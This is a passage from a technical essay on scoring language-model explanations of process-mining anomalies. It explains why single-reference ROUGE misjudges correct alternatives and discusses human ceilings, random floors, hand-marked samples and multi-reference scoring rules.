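The first alignment has a log move for 'Procure' in step 2 and a model move for it in step 4, which means 'Procure' came too early. In the second, 'Select' is missing in step 2 and surplus in step 4, so it came too late. Both alignments have a cost of 2.

Raun and Awad (2022), in *I Will Survive*, call this a known drawback of alignments, because the interpretation depends on which optimal alignment the program returns. *All Optimal k-Bounded Alignments Using the FM-Index* (2025) notes that most techniques compute only one optimal alignment. In an example in *A Scalable and Near-Optimal Conformance Checking Approach for Long Traces* (2024), two alignments tie and the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. A reference based on a single alignment would therefore have the same weakness as the references Guan and colleagues used.

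Computing all optimal alignments helps, but counting them can overstate the number of valid explanations, because two alignments may differ only in the order of their moves. *DeepAlign* (Nolle, Seeliger and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the trace a, b, c, x, e for a process that should run a, b, c, d, e. One optimal alignment removes x and then adds d, and the other adds d first, but both describe the same fault. Bär, Wynn and Leemans (2025, *Technical Report with Proofs for A Full Picture in Conformance Checking*) deal with such duplicates for models built from nested blocks by converting every alignment to a standard form. They prove that each alignment has exactly one standard form and that their search finds all the optimal ones.

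Some duplicates would remain even after this. If B and C run twice in a row, giving A, B, C, B, C, D, there are three equally good ways to choose the B and the C that match the model. Each matches different events in the trace, so reordering the moves can't merge them, although a reader would describe all three as "B and C ran twice".

The number of optimal alignments can also be lower than the number of valid explanations. In Guan and colleagues' example, the trace A, B, E, C, D has only one optimal alignment. Treating E as misplaced costs 2 and treating C and D as misplaced costs 4, but both explanations are correct. Of the 20 wrong orders in the five-activity process, only the six in which the swapped blocks are equally long have two explanations of equal cost.

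The optimal alignment can even be a less sensible explanation than one with a higher cost. Bloemen, van Zelst and colleagues (2019), in *Aligning Observed and Modelled Behaviour by Maximizing Synchronous Moves and Using Milestones*, describe a system that either reports that it can't find a file, or opens the file, parses it, increments a counter and closes it. The trace contains only the parsing. Under the usual cost function, the optimal alignment removes the parsing and adds "file not found", for a total cost of 2. Keeping the parsing and adding the three missing steps has a cost of 3. Bloemen and colleagues find it illogical to conclude that the file was missing when the system recorded parsing it. They propose a cost function in which model moves (added steps) have a cost close to zero, and this produces the second explanation.

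The loan exclusion raises the same problem. The alignment favours an acceptance because that means removing only one step, the rejection, rather than the two steps with the acceptance pack. If the applicant was not eligible, the pack was the mistake, but the trace doesn't record the result of the eligibility check.

For simulated anomalies, Guan and colleagues' program could find the alternatives more directly, because it already contains the process models and the six ways of making an anomaly. It could apply every permitted change to every normal trace of a model and record all the changes that lead to the same faulty trace. The filled-in template for each of these changes would be a valid alternative. The list would leave out free wording and blocks of more than three activities, but it would show how often the single reference was an arbitrary choice.

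### Two trips that began before approval

Real logs don't record how a fault came about, so people have to decide which explanations to accept. DABL gave different diagnoses for two trips in the travel-permit log that began too soon. In the first trace, 'Start trip' comes before the permit request, and DABL's diagnosis was that it "should not be executed". In the second, 'Start trip' comes just after the request, and DABL's diagnosis was that it came too early and belongs after the director's final approval. In both traces, administration, the budget owner, the supervisor and the director approve the permit later.

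Alignments clarify how these diagnoses are related. Nolle and colleagues define an early activity as one that happens too soon and is therefore missing later. An alignment represents it with a log move where the activity occurs and a model move where it belongs. The first diagnosis covers only the log move, while the second covers both. Removing just 'Start trip' from the first trace would leave an 'End trip' without a start.

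The first diagnosis identifies the right activity but is incomplete. Whether it counts as correct depends on the purpose. It's good enough for an auditor who wants to know which step to look into, but not for software that has to correct the trace. A rule like Camburu and colleagues' partial marking might give it half a mark. The scorer should decide how to mark such answers before seeing any scores, to avoid being tempted to accept whatever the model produced.

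A third trace in the same log has two faults, so two diagnoses are correct. The trip starts after the supervisor's approval but before the director's, and the permit is then rejected. DABL's explanation is that the rejection and the trip exclude each other. It would also be correct to say that the trip started before the final approval.

### How other tasks compare

Process anomalies are one of many subjects in which a question has several correct answers. The table compares explaining them with other tasks researchers use to test language models.

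| Task | How two correct answers can differ | What decides whether an answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Words and word order | The source text |
| Summarising | Choice of points, and wording | The document, and a view of what matters in it |
| Dialogue | The whole reply | The conversation so far |
| Question answering | Interpretation of the question, or name for the same thing | The evidence |
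| Code | Method, structure and names | The specification, often through tests |
| Explaining an inference | Number of reasons, and wording | The two sentences and their label |
| Explaining a process anomaly | Activity at fault, kind of fault, and wording | The trace and the process model |

In translation, the source text fixes most of the content, and Gupta and colleagues note that word-overlap measures agree well with human judgment on this task. Summaries vary more because two good writers may select different points. Correct programs can look completely different, but a tester can run them. Explanations of process anomalies vary less than dialogue, and like code, they can be tested if a process model is available. A program can correct the trace as the explanation suggests and check the result against the model.

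Question answering has the best figures on the number of valid answers. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) started from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and that earlier researchers had treated as having one answer each. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, they found both the London premiere on 4 November 2001 and the general release on 16 November.

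| Part of the data | 1 answer | 2 answers | 3 answers | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (10,036 questions) | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development (2,002) | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Test (2,004) | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

The result depends partly on how hard people look. One worker handled each training question, while two handled each development or test question and a third person checked and combined their answers. Min and colleagues think this is why the training questions appear less ambiguous. The test set also contains more difficult questions. *ASQA* (2022), which later used the 7,207 questions that at least one worker had marked as ambiguous, found between 2 and 46 interpretations per question and dropped the 417 questions that had more than six.

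Min and colleagues also found that recognising valid answers is easier than thinking of them. The F1 between the two workers' lists of answers was only 60.8 per cent, but on a sample of 50 questions, the F1 between the checked answers and the researchers' own was 89.0 per cent. For process anomalies, it would therefore make sense to show people a computed list of candidate explanations and ask which are correct, as well as asking them to write their own.

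A language model cannot yet safely replace this search. *A²Search* (2025) trained a small model to give several answers when a question has several. The model gave a single answer to 77.1 per cent of the AmbigQA questions, whereas people found a single answer for about half. A larger model might come closer to the human figure, but somebody would still have to check its answers.

### The human ceiling

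Counting the valid answers shows how often a correct explanation could differ from the reference, but not how many points it would lose. For that, one can measure how well correct human answers score against each other. This figure is the human ceiling. It takes five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of questions. For process anomalies, include enough traces of each kind, because the templates give the kinds different scores.
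2. Ask several people to answer each question independently, using the same information as the model.
3. Have someone else check the answers and remove the wrong ones.
4. Score each person's answer against the other people's answers, with the same software and settings as for the model, and take the average.
5. Score the model against the same human answers and compare the two averages.

In the second step, each person should give the one answer that seems most natural. Gupta and colleagues asked each worker for four different replies to a conversation, which is a good way to find valid alternatives. But using that method here would make the human ceiling too low, because people who have to vary their answers agree less.

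The checks in the third step matter because errors also lower the ceiling. Gupta and colleagues had workers rate the collected replies, with irrelevant ones mixed in to catch careless raters. The raters found 92 per cent of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95 per cent of the original references. Camburu and colleagues estimated that 9.62 per cent of their human explanations were wrong, even after they had replaced some uninformative ones.

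For the fourth step, *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (2021) treats one person's answer as the reference and another's as the system's output, and averages the scores over all pairs. This works if the model's score is also an average over single references. If the model's answer can match any of several references, human answers and the model's must be compared with the same number of references, which a method called the jackknife ensures.

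Suppose four people explain the equipment trace using DABL's templates. Three write that 'Procure' came too early and one writes that 'Select' came too late. Of the six pairs of answers, three are identical and score 1, and the other three have a ROUGE-2 of 0.71, so the human ceiling is their average, 0.85. A model that gives the majority's explanation averages 0.93 against the four answers, and one that gives the minority's averages 0.78. Both explanations are right, so a score below the ceiling on one trace is weak evidence of a mistake. Over hundreds of traces, a model that scores well below the ceiling is probably making mistakes or giving explanations that few people choose.

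For DABL, the people would have to use the templates. Otherwise, if one wrote the early sentence, another the late sentence and a third the plain sentence about the company buying equipment too soon, only the first two would have any ROUGE-2 overlap, and the ceiling would fall to 0.24. DABL's average of 74 per cent would then be far above the human ceiling, but only because DABL had learned the reference wording and the people hadn't.

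The random floor, at the other end of the scale, is the score of answers paired with the references of other questions. A DABL score of 74 is 26 points short of 100. With a ceiling of 76, nearly all of those points would come from ordinary disagreement between correct explanations. With a ceiling of 95, most would have another cause, probably mistakes.

A model can also reach the ceiling with mostly wrong answers. Camburu and colleagues collected three human explanations for each test pair. They scored both the third explanation and a model's explanation against the first two, using BLEU, an overlap measure similar to ROUGE that is common in translation. They then marked the model's first 100 test explanations by hand, and later did the same for two other models.

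| Source of the explanations | BLEU (0 to 100) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22.51 | about 90% |
| Model that predicts the label, then explains it | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Model that explains first, then predicts the label | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| The same with attention, which lets it refer back to individual words | 27.58 | 64.27% |

The figure for people comes from a separate sample of 1,000 explanations. The first model's figure covers only the 80 pairs whose label it predicted correctly, so its share of correct explanations across all 100 was lower. That model's BLEU score almost equals the human score, although about two thirds of those explanations are wrong. BLEU ranks the three models in the right order, but it scores the other two above people even though they make far more mistakes. Because the human score was so low and the first model nearly matched it, Camburu and colleagues concluded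 that BLEU was unreliable for their task and relied on marking by hand.

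## Testing whether the score tracks correctness

The first model in Camburu and colleagues' study nearly matched the human BLEU score with explanations that were mostly wrong, which they found out only by marking a sample by hand. Anyone who scores process explanations with ROUGE can run the same kind of check. It has four steps:

1. Compute the random floor.
2. Draw a random sample of answers and have people mark each one correct or wrong, without showing them its score or its reference.
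3. Count the correct answers with low scores and the wrong answers with high scores.
4. If the test compares several systems, check separately whether their average scores put them in the right order.

The last two steps can give different results. A measure may misjudge many individual answers and still rank systems correctly. It may also be right about most answers but rank two systems wrongly, if its mistakes mostly affect one of them.

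### The random floor

A program computes the floor by shuffling the references so that no answer keeps its own, then scoring the answers again with the same settings. The answers don't change, so their length and style can't explain a drop in the score. The remaining score is the credit that any answer in the test set would get against any reference.

Testing DABL's explanations requires shuffling the references in two ways. The first shuffle gives each explanation the reference of any other trace. The second gives it the reference of a different trace with the same kind of anomaly, so that the template matches and only the activities are wrong. Guan and colleagues don't report the score under either shuffle, but both can be estimated from the templates. The figures below assume that the six kinds of anomaly are equally common, that each slot holds one activity with a three-word name, and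 that different names have no words in common.

| What each explanation is scored against | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The reference of any other trace (estimate) | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| The reference of another trace with the same kind of anomaly (estimate) | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Its own reference (DABL's reported average on unseen processes) | 0.74 | 0.76 |

On these assumptions, a model that always recognised the kind of anomaly but never named the right activities would score 0.48 in ROUGE-2. DABL's average is 0.55 above the lower floor but only 0.26 above this higher one, so recognising the kind of anomaly could account for much of its lead over chance. Real activity names often share words such as "application" or "order", which would raise both floors.

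*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used a random floor for questions that have no single right answer, such as which job is the least stressful. The researchers kept 11,528 of the questions they collected from the Reddit forum AskReddit, and used the replies people had posted as references. The questions had 56 replies on average, but half of them had 14 or fewer. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered every question. For the first three measures in the table, the researchers compared each answer with every reply and kept the best score. For cosine similarity, they took the average over the replies.

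| Measure | Scores of the five models | Random floor |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 5.37 to 7.21 | 1.50 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.72 to 21.78 | 12.27 |
| BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings | 85.34 to 86.59 | 84.25 |
| Cosine similarity between embeddings of whole texts | 28.63 to 29.20 | 4.69 |

Each model would still get more than half of its ROUGE-L score if it had answered a different question. A BERTScore of 86 is only about two points above chance, so it does not indicate close agreement.

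A score above the floor shows that an answer is on topic, but the answer can still be wrong. In the equipment example, the false explanation that contradicts the reference scores 0.76 on ROUGE-2, well above both estimated floors.

### Marking a sample by hand

The people who mark process explanations need the trace and the process model. If they also saw the reference, they might reject valid alternatives for differing from it, the same error the test is meant to detect in ROUGE. If they mark 200 randomly drawn explanations and find 80 per cent correct, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. About 40 explanations would then be wrong, enough to see whether wrong explanations often get high scores.

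Sorting the scores into high and low requires a pass mark, and there may be no good one for process explanations. In the equipment example, the correct mirror statement scores lower than all three false statements, so any pass mark that accepts it accepts them too.

AUROC needs no pass mark. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The equipment example has two correct statements: the reference, which scores 1, and the mirror statement. The reference outscores all three false statements and the mirror statement outscores none, so the correct statement scores higher in three of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.5. The same calculation on 200 marked explanations could show how ROUGE performs on DABL's whole test set, which five hand-picked sentences can't.

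*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE with human marks on factual questions rather than explanations. Three people independently marked 200 answers that Mistral 7B, a small open model, had given to questions from Google searches. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.799, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study then checked two automatic methods against the human marks. One rejected an answer if its ROUGE-L was below 0.3. In the other, GPT-4o mini judged the answer given the question and the reference.

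| Method | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| Language-model judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Precision and recall here describe how well a method finds false answers, not how many words two texts share. Precision is the share of rejected answers that really were false. At 0.401, about 60 per cent of the answers that ROUGE rejected were right. The study doesn't give the underlying counts, but only one set of whole numbers for 200 answers fits all the figures:

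| Verdict | False according to people | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 67 | 100 |
| ROUGE-L of 0.3 or more | 3 | 30 |
| Judge: false | 67 | 24 |
| Judge: correct | 3 | 106 |

ROUGE and the judge each missed only three false answers, but ROUGE rejected 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge rejected 24. Two sentences in the study's text describe ROUGE as having "high precision", and one of them also states that it fails to detect many false answers. Both claims contradict the study's table and abstract.

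The most common error was to reject a correct answer for being longer than the reference. For example, the reference for when *Pride and Prejudice* was written is "1813". The model gave the year in a 12-word sentence that also named Jane Austen. Only one word matches, so ROUGE-L is 2/13, or 0.15, and the answer fails. The opposite error occurred on a question about the number of episodes in a season of *Grey's Anatomy*. "23 episodes" is wrong, but it shares one of its two words with the reference "24 episodes", so it scores 0.5 and passes.

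The sample makes ROUGE look worse than it is, because the researchers deliberately chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The appendix describes the whole sample this way, but that can't be literally true, because each method caught 67 of the 70 false answers, so the two must have agreed on at least 64.

*The Illusion of Progress* had no human marks for the full sets of questions, so it used the judge's verdicts instead. ROUGE's precision was 0.63 for Mistral's answers and 0.73 for those of Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model. Its AUROC was 0.83 for Mistral and 0.88 for Llama, the highest of the five automatic measures compared. ROUGE therefore ordered these answers fairly well, and much of the problem came from the pass mark of 0.3. Choosing a pass mark on one marked sample and testing it on another is safer.

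A deliberately chosen sample can still give a fair estimate if the scorer weights each group's result by its share of all explanations. Suppose 20 per cent of explanations score below 0.5. The scorer marks 100 from this group and 100 from the rest, and finds that 50 per cent of the first sample and 90 per cent of the second are correct. The estimated share of correct explanations is then 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 90, or 82 per cent. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 70 per cent.

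The sample must also include explanations with high scores. *ExCritique* (2026), which presents a tool for examining large numbers of explanations, reports interviews with nine people who work with such explanations. All nine called automatic scoring a popular choice, but they found the scores hard to interpret and check. Their datasets are too large to read in full, so they look at samples, and one way to pick examples is to filter for low scores. This filter finds correct explanations that the measure scores too low but misses all the wrong ones that it scores too high.

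### Ranking systems by their averages

Lin's 2004 validation of ROUGE used only each system's average scores. On single-document summaries with one reference, ROUGE-L had a correlation with human marks of 0.83 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data, about as strong as ROUGE-2's. The 2001 data covered 12 systems with 149 summaries each, and the 2002 data covered 14 systems with 295 each.

The correlations were lower for 100-word summaries that each covered several documents. With one reference, they were 0.49, 0.62 and 0.50 for ROUGE-L in the three years of data, and 0.55, 0.83 and 0.69 for ROUGE-2. Lin suspected that the samples were too small, since most of these tests had only about 30 summaries per system.

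Lin's human judges also compared each summary with a single human-written one, even when several were available. A good summary that made different points could therefore lose marks from both the judges and ROUGE, and the correlation between their scores would stay high. The test fairly checked whether a program could replace this kind of marking, but it couldn't show how many marks a valid alternative loses.

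A single reference can still rank systems correctly, and a formula shows why. Let *c* be the share of a system's answers that are correct, *k* the average score of its correct answers and *w* the average score of its wrong ones. Then:

average score = *w* + *c* × (*k* − *w*)

If *k* and *w* are the same for every system and *k* is higher than *w*, the system with more correct answers always has the higher average. The reference can be unfair to many individual answers without changing this ranking, as long as it is equally unfair to every system. Chance differences between systems shrink as the number of questions grows.

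The score can rank systems wrongly when *k* or *w* differs between them. Suppose every trace resembles the equipment example, and the references usually describe the fault as an early activity. System A explains 90 per cent of the traces correctly, but nine out of ten of its correct explanations are mirror statements, which score 0.71 each. System B explains 80 per cent correctly, and nine out of ten of its correct explanations match the reference. Wrong explanations score 0.53 for both. A averages 0.72 and B averages 0.88, so the less accurate system scores higher. More traces wouldn't help, because the error is the same on each of them.

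*The Illusion of Progress* has a real example of this. The table gives the percentage of answers counted as correct by a ROUGE-L pass mark of 0.3 and by the judge. In the "with examples" rows, each model first saw five sample questions with short answers.

| Question set | ROUGE: Llama | ROUGE: Mistral | Judge: Llama | Judge: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, no examples | 24.2 | 7.8 | 43.2 | 39.0 |
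| NQ-Open, with examples | 28.1 | 20.9 | 29.2 | 35.8 |
| SQuAD, no examples | 20.2 | 5.8 | 25.0 | 25.3 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 22.0 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA, no examples | 58.8 | 29.0 | 71.1 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA, with examples | 63.7 | 53.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 |

Llama scores higher than Mistral under ROUGE in all six rows, but Mistral scores higher under the judge in four, two of them by only 0.3 points. The form of Mistral's answers probably explains the disagreement. On NQ-Open, the short examples raised Mistral's ROUGE result from 7.8 to 20.9 per cent, while its judge result fell slightly. The judge makes mistakes too, but it is hard to attribute the 14-point ROUGE gap on SQuAD to those alone, since the two models are equal there under the judge.

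To measure how often such errors change a ranking, Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, compared every pair of 17 summarisation systems. ROUGE-4, which counts four-word sequences, disagreed with expert ratings about which system was better on 29.6 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Wei and Jia estimated that 29.4 per cent would remain even with unlimited summaries and ratings, so almost all of the error was bias, which more test questions can't remove. The bias persisted even with up to 11 references per summary.

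Wei and Jia also criticise the correlation coefficient that Lin reported, because one very good or very bad system can inflate it. Lin's tests included one or two simple baselines, which may have inflated it. Counting the pairs of systems that a measure ranks correctly avoids the problem.

Human ratings, by contrast, are unbiased on average but vary a lot, according to Wei and Jia, so a small sample can rank two similar systems wrongly. In machine translation, detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 ratings, even if raters never contradicted themselves. A hand-marked sample of 200 explanations can show whether ROUGE scores reflect correctness, but it is too small to distinguish a system that is 80 per cent correct from one that is 82 per cent correct.

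The models in Krishnappa and colleagues' study were probably too similar for any of the measures to rank them reliably. Cosine similarity separated real answers from mismatched ones best, but the five models scored within 0.6 points of each other on it. BERTScore's precision seemed to separate the models best, with a largest gap of 0.63 in Cohen's *d* (the difference in averages divided by the spread of scores), which counts as medium. But it ranked the models almost exactly by answer length, and the gap fell to 0.09 when Krishnappa and colleagues corrected for length. ROUGE-L shows a similar pattern. The two models with the shortest answers, 12 and 15 words on average, scored 21.09 and 21.78, while the three with answers of 27 to 33 words scored between 16.72 and 18.08.

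Krishnappa and colleagues then had three language-model judges (Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Yi-1.5) rate the answers to 1,000 of the questions from 1 to 5 on how directly they addressed the question and how well they reflected the replies. Real answers averaged between 4.07 and 4.59 for directness, and mismatched ones about 1.2. Real answers averaged between 2.85 and 3.20 for reflecting the replies, and mismatched ones between 1.11 and 1.18. The judges agreed closely with one another, though this was easier because the mismatched answers were obviously off topic.

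The judges didn't clearly separate the models either. No two models differed by more than 0.16 on how well their answers reflected the replies. The gap reached 0.57 on directness, but the judges gave higher scores to the models with longer answers. The five models may be about equally good, or the judges and the automatic measures may all fail to detect a difference. The study can't show which is true because no people rated the answers.

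For process explanations, a scorer can avoid this uncertainty by building artificial systems of known quality. One could give only mirror statements, all of them correct. Another could copy the reference for 60 per cent of the traces and name two wrong activities for the rest. If all the traces resembled the equipment example, ROUGE-2 would be 0.71 for the first system and 0.81 for the second, wrongly ranking the second higher. Running this test on DABL's real test set would show how often such misrankings occur.

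### Tests on explanations

Studies that compare automatic scores with people's ratings of explanations mostly find that word-overlap measures do badly. In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) collected written explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of one event depends on others. Embedding-based measures such as BERTScore and BLEURT correlated better with people's ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) found the same for explanations of why a post is implicitly hateful, which people had rated for informativeness and clarity.

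A measure can also track some qualities of an answer but not others. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore matched people's judgments of an explanation's grammar well, but not their judgments of whether it was sufficient or concise. People approved a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores.

*The Oracle and The Prism* (2025) describes the opposite error in explanations of why a system recommends a film or a restaurant. The baseline system had a high ROUGE-L partly because the references were its own earlier output, so an explanation could repeat a reference's invented details and score well. People preferred a competing system, Prism, despite its lower ROUGE-L, mainly because it was more faithful to the facts. DABL's references come from the simulation, so they contain no invented details.

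Reviews that cover more tasks report similar problems. *Tell Me Why* (2024), which explains verdicts on health claims, calls the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings of explanations "generally quite low", so it adds human evaluation. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews how researchers have validated such measures and finds that many studies report inconsistent results or no correlation with human judgment. In one of those studies, which tested models that write harmful code, ROUGE-4 and BLEU-4 failed to reflect whether the code was correct. Exact match and edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) did better.

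None of this work concerns process anomalies, and ratings of clarity or informativeness don't measure whether an explanation is correct. Embedding-based scores aren't better on every task either. In *The Illusion of Progress*, where the task was to judge whether factual answers were right, BERTScore had a lower AUROC than ROUGE for both models (0.77 against 0.88 for Llama, and 0.73 against 0.83 for Mistral). It would therefore be a mistake to replace ROUGE with BERTScore for process explanations without first testing both on a marked sample.

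### Shared tasks in 2026

Organisers of shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same test, still use ROUGE. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2* (Xie, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking of 12 systems that answered 256 questions about company reports and financial news. The ranking used only ROUGE-1, which counts the individual words an answer shares with the one stored answer to each question. The best system scored 31.18 per cent, and the top four were within 0.79 points of each other.

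Xie and colleagues warn that the score is not a proxy for factual correctness and that the results don't establish reliable differences among the leaders. They recommend that future editions add checks of meaning or have people check the facts. They published no baseline. A random baseline would have shown how much of the 31 per cent comes from the financial vocabulary and section labels that many answers share.

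Another 2026 task, LongEval-RAG, had systems answer questions from a fixed set of scientific documents and used ROUGE-L as one of its main measures. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (Yang and Wu, 2026) reports nine runs that scored from 0.147 to 0.167. Two of these runs had the same effective settings but scored 0.147 and 0.155. Differences in the wording of the answers probably caused this gap, which is 40 per cent of the range.

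The run with the highest ROUGE-L was not the best on any of the other five measures Yang and Wu report. It covered 29.2 per cent of the facts a correct answer should contain, while another run covered 36.7 per cent with a ROUGE-L of 0.157. Because there are only 47 questions, Yang and Wu treat such small differences as suggestive. Running the same system twice, as they did, is an easy way to find out how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

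## Scoring against several references

When a marked sample shows that ROUGE penalizes correct explanations, the obvious remedy is to score against more than one correct reference. In the equipment example, the correct statement that 'Select necessary work equipment' came too late scored below three false ones because the single reference attributed the anomaly to 'Procure work equipment'. With both statements as references, the program has to turn two scores into one, and the result depends on how it combines them.

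### Four ways to combine references

Under the best-match rule, the program scores the candidate against each reference separately and keeps the highest score. Gupta and colleagues chose this rule for conversations because a good reply has to resemble only one of the possible good replies. Under the average rule, the program takes the mean of the separate scores.

Pooling merges the references before counting. Lin's basic formula for ROUGE-N adds up the matches with all the references and divides by the total number of n-grams in them, so a phrase that occurs in several references counts several times. Lin thought this was right for summaries because people normally prefer a summary that is close to the consensus. BLEU also pools the references, but it gives credit for a candidate n-gram that occurs in any of them, and counts repeats only up to the largest number of times the n-gram occurs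 in a single reference, as *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) explains.

Lin's software uses the jackknife. With *M* references, the program leaves out one, finds the best match among the other *M* − 1, repeats this until it has left out each reference once, and averages the *M* results. The reference closest to the candidate is missing from only one of these rounds, where the runner-up takes its place. If *s*₁ is the highest of the separate scores and *s*₂ the second highest, this comes to:

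jackknife score = ((*M* − 1) × *s*₁ + *s*₂) / *M*

With two references, the jackknife score is the average of the candidate's scores against each. As the number of references grows, it approaches the score against the best match. For example, a candidate that is identical to one of ten references and scores 0.71 against the next closest gets a jackknife score of 0.97.

The table gives the ROUGE-2 scores of five statements about the equipment trace under each rule. The single reference is the statement that names 'Procure' as the cause, and the other columns use both correct statements as references. The jackknife and Lin's pooled formula give the same scores as the "Average" column, because there are only two references and they are equally long.

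| Candidate | Correct? | One reference | Best match | Average | Pooled as in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'Procure' is too early and belongs after 'Select' | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 'Select' is too late and belongs before 'Procure' | yes | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 'Add personal data' is too early and belongs after 'Select' | no | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 'Procure' is too late and belongs before 'Select' | no | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
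| 'Select' is too early and belongs after 'Procure' | no | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Under best match, both correct statements score 1 and every false one scores less, so the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1. The false statements' scores don't fall, however. The one about 'Add personal data' stays at 0.76, and the one that 'Procure' came too late rises from 0.76 to 0.88 because the new reference uses the same late template.

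The jackknife raises the mirror statement from 0.71 to 0.85 but lowers the original reference from 1 to 0.85, which leaves both only 0.03 above two statements that recommend the order already in the trace. In ROUGE-L, all four statements score 0.86. Pooling as in BLEU also leaves a narrow gap, because a false statement can match "activity procure" in one reference and "too late" in the other.

Lin adopted the jackknife to compare computers with people fairly. The reference summaries were usually the only human summaries available, so a person's summary could be scored against only the other *M* − 1, and the computer's summary had to be scored against the same number. Suppose again that four people explain the equipment trace, and three blame 'Procure' while one blames 'Select'. If each explanation is scored by its best match among the other three, the majority's explanations get 1 each and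 the minority's gets 0.71, so the human ceiling is 0.93. A model that gives 'Select' as the cause would score 1 against all four references and would seem to beat people. Under the jackknife it scores 0.93, the same as the ceiling.

Best match is the better rule for grading explanations of anomalies. Each reference is a complete answer, so a model shouldn't lose points for giving the less popular of two correct explanations. The jackknife is useful for comparing a model with the human ceiling.

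### Where the references come from

A scorer can ask more people to write references, have a language model paraphrase the existing one, or have a program list the valid answers by rule. Each source covers different ways that correct answers vary.

| Source | Other wording | Other accounts of the fault | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More human writers | yes | only those the writers think of | cost, and human mistakes |
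| Paraphrases by a language model | yes | no | some change the meaning |
| Enumeration by rule | no | all that the rules can express | needs a process model |

Human writers can differ in every respect, but they don't do so automatically. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020), linguists asked to paraphrase 100 translated sentences made only minor changes at first. They wrote very different sentences once they were told to change as much as they could without changing the meaning. People also overlook possible explanations, as the differing lists from Min and colleagues' workers showed.

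Language models make it easy to paraphrase references. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite each reference ten times with ten different instructions, such as to change the sentence structure or use less formal language. This improved the scores more than ten rewrites from a single plain instruction to paraphrase. Another version of GPT-3.5 classified 94.6 per cent of the rewritten sentences as keeping the meaning. In *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References*, Oh, Go and colleagues (2023) had two people check 50 paraphrases of quiz questions from each of their models. The meaning was kept in 93 per cent of ChatGPT's paraphrases and 79 per cent of those from GPT-3, which was prompted without examples. Current models presumably make fewer mistakes.

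Even a perfect paraphraser would miss other explanations, because it is given only the reference and told to keep its meaning. It can turn "'Procure work equipment' came too early" into "the company bought the equipment too soon", but it can't produce a sentence that blames 'Select', because that is a different claim. Oh and colleagues gave their models only the stored question, not the passage it came from, because earlier work had found it risky to let a language model write new questions. They list as a limitation that their references don't cover questions with other answers.

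A scorer could give the language model the trace and the process model and ask for other explanations. The language model would then be diagnosing the fault itself, and any mistake it made would be recorded as a correct answer unless somebody checked it. Tang and colleagues also warn that rewording professional terms can make scores inaccurate in fields such as finance and biomedicine. Activity names are such terms in a process explanation. "Choose the tools" may be a fair paraphrase of 'Select necessary work equipment', but a clerk couldn't find it in the log, so the scorer should tell the language model to keep activity names unchanged.

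*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* recommends combining overlap scores over several diverse, well-written references that have the same meaning. This is sound advice for summaries of the Apollo 11 mission, but for process anomalies, requiring the same meaning would exclude the alternatives that matter most, which are explanations that differ in meaning.

For simulated anomalies, the generator that Guan and colleagues built can produce the references by filling in a template for every permitted change that leads to the faulty trace. It has to apply the grammar rules they describe, such as replacing "activities" and "they" with "activity" and "it" when only one activity is at fault.

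Exclusions need the longest lists. When a choice has more than two branches, the template puts the activities of one branch on one side and those of all the other branches on the other. If a trace contains three single activities that exclude each other, any of the three can stand alone, on either side, and the other two can appear in either order. That makes 12 correct sentences, and Guan and colleagues' reference is one of them.

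A list of this kind contains only template sentences. This works for DABL, which learned to write in the templates, and the scorer could even drop ROUGE and count exact matches. For a chatbot that explains faults in its own words, the scorer would have to list the accounts by rule and then have a language model paraphrase each one.

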